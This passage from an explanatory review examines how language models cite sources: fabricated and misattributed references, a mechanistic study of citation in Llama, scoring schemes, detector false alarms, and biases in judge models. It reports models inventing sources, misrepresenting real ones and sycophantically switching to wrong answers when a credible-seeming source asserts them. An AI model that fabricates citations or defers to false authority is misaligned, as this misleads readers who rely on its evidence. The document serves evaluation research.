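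| Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 gave far fewer bad references, but almost the same share of its claims cited a valid reference that didn't support them. Opus 4.5 improved on both measures. Even after a reader confirms that a source exists and that its details are right, the chance that it doesn't support the claim is about 24% for Opus 4.5 and 49% for GPT-5.2, both with search. So checking that sources exist catches only a small part of the errors when a model can search.

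Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are easier to get right because they appear in many places online, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. Search doesn't always give the models these details, because many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The researchers also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT cited more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from sensibly choosing sources it could read, rather than from reading difficult papers more accurately.

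Search helped less with legal questions. With search, Opus 4.5's failure rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so an earlier mistake becomes part of the text it continues.

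A separate experiment used 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either obscure or made up. Models were more likely to answer that they didn't know about the made-up ones, and tended to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because their training data contained just enough for them to recognise the names. This fits the main results, since a model with partial information about a real paper can cite it correctly and still invent its findings.

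In HalluHard, Opus 4.5 with search got both the reference and the content right for 70.4% of its claims about research. HalluHard examines only claims that come with a citation, so the nearest figure from 2023 is the 74.5% of citations that supported their sentences. The lower figure doesn't show that AI search has failed to improve, because HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult. Half of its research questions come from papers that had been cited between 5 and 30 times.

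All the models in the paper date from 2025, and current models probably do better. Within the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, larger models failed less often than smaller ones, and the average failure rate without search or extended reasoning fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. It is harder to guess whether newer models have narrowed the gap between finding a source and representing it accurately.

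### When a source supports a claim but didn't influence it

Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether two drugs interact. The assistant learned the answer in training, and its search returns a leaflet that gives the same answer. If the assistant answers from memory and cites the leaflet, the citation passes every check described so far. But it lacks citation faithfulness, because the leaflet didn't influence the answer.

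Whether the assistant used the leaflet or answered from memory hardly matters to a patient who only wants to know if the claim is true, since the leaflet supports it. It matters more for predicting the assistant's later answers. If the manufacturer revises the leaflet, an assistant that uses it will give the new advice, but one that answers from memory may give the old advice and cite the revised leaflet, which no longer supports it.

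An accurate long quotation is some evidence that the source influenced the answer, because a model is unlikely to produce the same words independently. But the model may have reached its answer before searching for a quotation.

A more direct test is to remove the document and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the document probably influenced it, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous because a model that learned the fact in training will give the same answer with or without the document.

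*How Do LLMs Cite?*, a June 2026 study by Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss, examines the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that anyone can inspect. The researchers asked the model simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and ran each one twice. In one run, the prompt included a document with the answer, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the other, it included an irrelevant sentence of similar form. They instructed the model to add "[1]" only if it had used the document.

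After the model has written "Kampala", it can either open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference as the difference between the scores it gave those two tokens. They then copied some of the model's intermediate calculations, called activations, from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. They scored each change like this:

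score = (patched preference − irrelevant-document preference) / (relevant-document preference − irrelevant-document preference)

Suppose the preference for a citation is +4 in a first run with the relevant document and −4 in a second run with the irrelevant one. If copying one part of the calculation from the first run into the second raises the second run's preference from −4 to −2, the score is 2/8, or 0.25, meaning that part restored a quarter of the difference between the runs. A score of 1 would mean it restored the whole difference.

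No single part of the model controlled citation. Copying the output of one useful component typically restored 10–30% of the preference, whereas disrupting one particular component removed more than 60%. This pattern would be expected if the model adds a citation only when several conditions all hold, since the failure of any one would prevent it.

Copying the activations at the second appearance of "Uganda", in the question, was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The model seems to mark the country as already mentioned in the document, and later parts of the model use this mark to determine whether to cite. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and that it may do this separately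 from working out the answer.

They also showed that they could control the behaviour. A 20% increase in the strength of the components that favoured citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and had little effect on the answers. Weakening the components that citation depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

The same changes did less for harder questions that required several documents. The model cited exactly the right documents for 0.1% of 6,808 questions before the changes and 2.4% after. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%. Strengthening the parts involved in citation apparently helped the model answer too, which casts some doubt on the idea that it cites and answers by separate processes.

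The study covers one small model and doesn't trace how that model produced its answers, so it shows what triggers a citation but not that the answers came from memory. Name matching is also hard to separate from real use of the document, because the relevant documents named the subject of the question and the irrelevant ones generally did not. A model that only matched names would have made the right decision almost every time.

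Testing the model with different documents could show whether it uses a document's content or cites it only because it mentions Uganda. One document could mention Uganda without naming its capital, for example by stating that the country borders Lake Victoria. If the model still answered "Kampala [1]", it would be citing the document because of the name alone. Another document could state, falsely, that the capital is Jinja, a different Ugandan city. A model that used this document would answer "Jinja". If it answered "Kampala" and still cited the document, it would be answering from memory and citing a source that contradicts its answer.

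## How an evaluation can score invented evidence separately

Suppose two AI assistants each make 100 claims and give a real, supporting source for 70 of them. Assistant A gives no source for the other 30 claims, while assistant B invents a source for each. An evaluation that reports only the rate of unsupported claims will score both assistants at 30%.

The two assistants may affect readers differently. A's readers can see which 30 claims lack a source, while B's readers see a source beside every claim, so the presence of a source doesn't help them decide which claims to believe (its likelihood ratio is exactly 1). The difference could be small in practice, since experiments have found that sources raise trust only slightly, but researchers can't study it with a score that treats the two assistants as equal.

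Some evaluations also report the share of citations that support their claims. This measure distinguishes A from B, but not B from a third assistant, C, which cites a real but irrelevant source for each of the 30 claims.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with real support | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Citations given | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Citations that support their claim | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Invented sources | 0 | 30 | 0 |
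| Real sources that don't support the claim | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Software that looks up every source would expose all of B's errors and none of C's, so their developers need different remedies.

An evaluation that rewards citations without checking them could rank B above A. Naboulsi trained a model to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations, such as how many there were. This model chose answers from post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations, although post-trained models also invented far more citations.

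### Six questions for each claim

An evaluator can tell these cases apart by asking the same questions about every claim, in this order:

| Question | What "no" means | Why the answer may be impossible to determine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the answer offer a source? | Unsupported claim; go to question 6 | A list at the end doesn't show which source belongs to which claim |
| 2. Does the source exist? | Fabricated source; go to question 6 | No index covers this kind of source |
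| 3. Does the answer identify it correctly? | Wrongly identified source | Public records lack the detail in question |
| 4. Does it contain any words quoted from it? | Fabricated quotation | The full text is unavailable |
| 5. Does it support the claim? | Misattribution | The text is unavailable or ambiguous |
| 6. Is the claim true on other evidence? | False claim | The evidence is missing or experts disagree |

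The true claim about bee dances that cited "Waggle Runs in Urban Hives" fails question 2 and passes question 6. The April Fool's story about bees in computers passes questions 1 to 5 and fails question 6. If an answer also includes the statement "I searched for this", the evaluator has to check it against the system's log, because none of the six questions covers it.

Questions 2 and 3 need separate results because researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucinated citation. Naboulsi counts a real paper with the wrong year as real, while Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, count it as hallucinated. *CiteAudit* (2026) excuses missing page numbers and formatting differences as long as a reader can still identify the work. The definition can change how citation checkers rank. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on 2,526 references with 14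 types of error, and a different checker came first when they stopped counting real works with wrong details as hallucinations. Readers who have separate results for the two questions can apply either definition.

A large share of citations may be impossible to classify. Naboulsi first checked 40,840 citations against five indexes and labelled 21.7% real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. These labels agreed with a hand-checked sample only 46% of the time, so Naboulsi used a language model with web search to re-examine every citation that the indexes hadn't confirmed.

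Dropping the undetermined cases can make the invention rate misleading. Suppose that of 100 sources, 60 exist, 10 don't, and 30 can't be determined. Dropping the 30 gives an invention rate of 14%, but the true rate could be anything from 10% to 40%. Evaluators should publish that range.

### One score or several

Evaluators can report the answers to these questions separately or combine them, as HalluHard does by failing a claim for either a bad reference or unsupported content. Jeong reports existence and support separately and treats support as the main measure, because a source can exist without supporting the claim. A model judge found that only 4.1% of GLM-5.1's 97 citations with working identifiers fully supported the claim, compared with 41.2% of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342.

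There is a reasonable case for a single score. A hospital choosing between two assistants has to pick one, and developers who train a model usually need one number to improve. If an evaluation reports six results, a company can advertise whichever looks best. A weighted score can also count worse errors more heavily. For example, *Understanding before verifying* (2026) classes a claim that goes somewhat beyond its source as a minor error and a claim that its source fails to support as a major one.

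Weights can work well if researchers check them against people's judgements. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) does this for text recognition software, which developers usually score by counting wrong characters. Readers rated how much damage the errors did. When the researchers ranked errors by a severity score, the top tenth accounted for 81–92% as much damage as the tenth that readers rated worst. When they ranked errors by the usual score, the top tenth accounted for only 29–55% as much.

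No comparable ratings seem to exist for invented sources. Suppose assistant D gives 15 invented sources and 5 misattributions, while assistant E gives 5 invented sources and 20 misattributions. If every error counts as 1 point, D does better, with 20 points to E's 25. If an invented source counts as 2, E does better, with 30 points to D's 35. The ranking changes when an invented source counts as 1.5, and nobody knows whether the right weight is above or below that. It could even be below 1, since misreading a real source might do more harm than inventing one.

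HALLMARK's weighted score reflects how much effort a person needs to detect each error, not how much harm the error does. Evaluators should therefore report the separate counts first. They can add a weighted score if they publish the weights and state how much the weights could change without changing the ranking.

### Questions that have no source

A good evaluation also gives a model credit for declining to invent a source. One way is to include questions for which no source exists, as Naboulsi did.

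Proving that a paper does not exist is hard. Naboulsi rejected a candidate question if its made-up title was within three character changes of a title in any of four indexes, or if a language model judged it too similar in meaning to one of the top search results. In a trial, the second test caught all 30 pairs of known near-duplicates. It also rejected three of six pairs of papers that were merely related, so it probably discarded some usable questions. The questions can also go out of date, since someone may later publish a paper that matches the made-up one.

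*MuninAI* (2026), which presents an AI system for research groups, tests abstention by withholding the documents the system is supposed to use. This avoids having to prove that no source exists anywhere.

Naboulsi counts a response without citations as free of fabrication. A model that never cites anything would get a perfect score on that measure alone, so the test also needs questions with well-known sources. An evaluator can then report how often the model finds a real source when one exists, how often it declines when none does, and how often it invents sources, calculated both with and without refusals.

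The wording of the request also affects how often models cite sources. When Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, 31.9% of responses contained a citation, compared with 67.7% when the prompt contained only the question. Some of the omitted citations would presumably have been real.

If developers need one number for training, they can give 1 point for a correct source, 0 for declining and −*k* for an invented one. If a source has probability *p* of being correct, the expected score for giving it is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, a model should give a source only if *p* is above 75%. When no source exists, *p* is zero and any source the model gives scores −3. Kalai and colleagues propose penalties of this kind, with the threshold stated in the question.

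### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 3% of references are invented, and a detector flags 95% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of real references (its specificity). Out of 10,000 references, it flags 285 of the 300 invented ones and 291 of the 9,700 real ones, so only about half of the references it flags are invented.

The raw count is misleading too, because 576 flags suggest an invention rate of 5.8%. An evaluator who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

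estimated rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The corrected estimate is (0.0576 − 0.03)/(0.95 − 0.03) = 0.03, or 3%, which is the true rate. When invention is rare, the correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed false alarm rate. If the evaluator thought that rate was 5% instead of 3%, the same flags would give an estimate of 0.8%.

False alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms as invention becomes more common. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao and colleagues report an invention rate of 3–13% for web addresses. At 13%, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

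Some real detectors are about this good. Li, Lin and Ma's CiteTracer caught 1,154 of 1,156 faulty references in one test and wrongly flagged 34 of 1,023 correct ones as hallucinated. If 3% of references were faulty, about 48% of its alarms would be correct. Most of the checkers in HALLMARK did worse. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger calculate that if 2% of references were hallucinated, only about 16% of alarms from the best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be correct. Gemini also missed more than half of the faulty references.

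Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised the share of faulty references it caught from 84% to 97%. It also raised the false alarm rate from 41% to 48%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it, or if a record contradicts it.

False alarms are also common in practice. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that looks for problems in scientific papers, including bad references. A language model reviewed 379 of the tool's findings and judged 14% correct, 60% wrong and the rest uncertain.

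People should therefore check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged references. Evaluators who plant errors to test a detector should check those errors too. For *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers altered legal citations so they would no longer support the text, but reviewers agreed in only 84–88% of cases that the alteration had worked. A detector that correctly accepted one of the remaining citations would be marked wrong.

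### When the judge is a language model

Evaluators often use a language model to judge whether a claim is true or whether a source supports it. The model might give too much weight to a citation. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for this by adding a fake citation to the worse of two answers and checking whether the model changes its choice.

Labels alone can affect a judge. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found in *The Silent Judge* that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when comparing pairs of answers, favoured those labelled as written by an expert. Newer models have a related weakness when they answer questions themselves. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four of them, including Claude Opus 5, questions they could already answer, along with a claim that a wrong option was correct. The models switched to the wrong option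 far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user.

Two benchmarks test the effect of citations on a larger scale. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) present the earlier one, FalseCite, in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*. It contains 82,000 false claims, each given alone, with a random source, and with a source that suits the subject. GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate was 24.0% without a citation, 63.6% with a random one and 61.0% with a suitable one. Citations also raised the rates of two small, older models by 8 to 19 percentage points.

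FalseCite counts a response as a hallucination if another model, GPT-4.1, labels it as one. GPT-4.1 couldn't search the web, so Mao and colleagues told it to judge only the claim if it couldn't verify the source. It passed a response that credited the *Wall Street Journal* with a nonexistent report about a basketball team, because it judged the statement about the team to be true. Yet the paper's examples of hallucination include a response that correctly said water falling from the sky is called rain, not "erosion", but accepted supposed data from the World Health Organization. The hallucination rate therefore seems to combine responses that accept false claims with responses that accept false sources, and it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the increase.

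AuthorityBench, from *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026), adds true claims. Its 220,564 prompts pair true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in all four combinations, across general knowledge, science, law and medicine. A judge model again labels each answer as a hallucination or not, but this one was told whether each claim was true. In effect, an answer counts as a hallucination if it endorses a false claim or denies a true one.

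Across seven models, the largest effect was on true claims, where adding a fabricated citation raised the hallucination rate by 3.2 points in DeepSeek V3.2 and by as much as 22.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised the rate in six of the seven models. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the rate in Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, raised it in three other models and made little difference in DeepSeek.

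Khurana and colleagues describe the results as deference to authority, but that doesn't fit all the models. The three models that improved on false claims also got worse on true claims by the most. The simplest explanation is that a citation made them more suspicious of any claim. Khurana and colleagues also call a true claim with a fabricated citation the worst combination for every model, but in their own figures Gemma 3 4B hallucinated less on those prompts (24.1%) than on false claims with no citation (42.2%).

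A yes-or-no label is particularly unhelpful for true claims with fabricated citations. The best response is to accept the claim and reject the source, but the judge couldn't check whether a source existed. A model that objected to the source might have received the same label as one that denied the claim. For general knowledge, even the "real" citations came from unrelated subjects, so a model also had good reason to object to those.

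Neither benchmark asked models to grade answers, so both are indirect evidence about judges. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges directly on answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. Given descriptions of both the old and new standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force, Gemini caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. A catalogue that lists an invented paper because other papers cite it could mislead a judge in the same way.

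This test's design would also work for invented sources. Each outdated citation had matching correct answers, such as the same citation in an answer about an earlier date, so a judge couldn't do well by flagging everything old. A judge also got credit only for giving the right reason. A similar test could present the same claim with a real source, with an invented source, and with no source, and credit the judge only if it identified the invented source as nonexistent.

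Giving the judge a narrower task also helps. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) instructs its judge to treat the quoted passage as the only evidence and, when two verdicts seem equally justified, to choose the one that gives the claim less credit. Software can check beforehand whether the source exists, so that a famous journal's name is less likely to affect the verdict.

### Whether the source suits the question

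A source can exist and support a claim but still be a poor choice, like the April Fool's story. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) therefore also assess whether a source suits the user's question. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask one another for expert advice, to ten models with web search. GPT-4o-mini classified 761,495 citations, which received scores from 1 to 5 on three scales, with a 1 or 2 counting as a failure.

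| Scale | Example of a failure | Citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fit between the question and the source's purpose | A promotional page for a factual question | 5.1% |
| Suitability of this type of source for the subject | A personal blog for a medical question | 27.1% |
| Fidelity of the answer to the source | A claim that the page doesn't contain | 30.6% |

Seo and colleagues call the last example "fabricated", but the page is real, so it is misattribution and not an invented source.

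GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source for 8.0% of its citations and misrepresented the source in 42.3%. Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable source more often (30.1%) but misrepresented it less often (12.3%). Averaging the two rates would give 25% for GPT-5 and 21% for Claude Haiku, which would hide this difference.

Seo and colleagues argue that the three kinds of failure are independent because 0.42% of citations failed on all three scales, which is exactly the product of the three failure rates. That match isn't enough to establish independence. Their other figures imply that about 6.6% of citations failed on both suitability and fidelity, but the expected share would be 8.3% if the two were independent. These two failures occur together less often than expected, which is another reason to report them separately.

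The study also shows why undetermined cases matter. The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses and left out the rest. Forums and blogs were more likely to block access, so the missing pages probably included many unsuitable sources. Any invented addresses would also be among the missing pages, so the three scales can't measure invention. Between 71% and 96% of each model's responses contained at least one citation that failed. The abstract describes the upper figure as a share of users, but it is a share of responses.

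An evaluation could add a seventh question, whether the type of source suits the subject, though this depends more on judgement than the others. Seo and colleagues defined a score for each combination of subject and type of source and had experts check the scores. A forum gets the highest score for programming and the lowest for medicine.

### Adding readers to the test

General factuality benchmarks mostly cover only the sixth question, whether a claim is true. SimpleQA, for example, consists of short questions with one correct answer and doesn't require evidence. If all 100 claims by assistants A and B were true, both would get full marks on such a test, even though B invented 30 sources. An evaluation that covers all six questions still measures only the answers, not what readers believe after reading them.

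To measure misplaced trust, researchers would need to ask readers how likely they think a claim is to be true. They could take equal numbers of true and false claims and randomly show each reader one of four versions: no source, a real source that supports the claim, a real source that doesn't, or an invented source that a model wrote for that claim. Readers could check the source, and software would record whether they did. Since invented sources would accompany true and false claims equally often, they would be no evidence either way, and if they made readers more confident on average than no source did, that added confidence would be misplaced. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which claims were false.

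If an invented source raised credence by 0.08 standard deviations, the size of the effect that Li and Aral found for links on trust, a study with one claim per reader would need about 2,450 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need fewer if each reader rated several claims.

Researchers could also use the results to set the missing weights for a single score. If an invented source worsened readers' average Brier score by 0.03 and a misread real source worsened it by 0.02, an invented source would count 1.5 times as much as a misread one, and assistants D and E would tie. Those weights would apply only to similar readers and similar ways of displaying sources, so researchers would have to measure them again for a different product.
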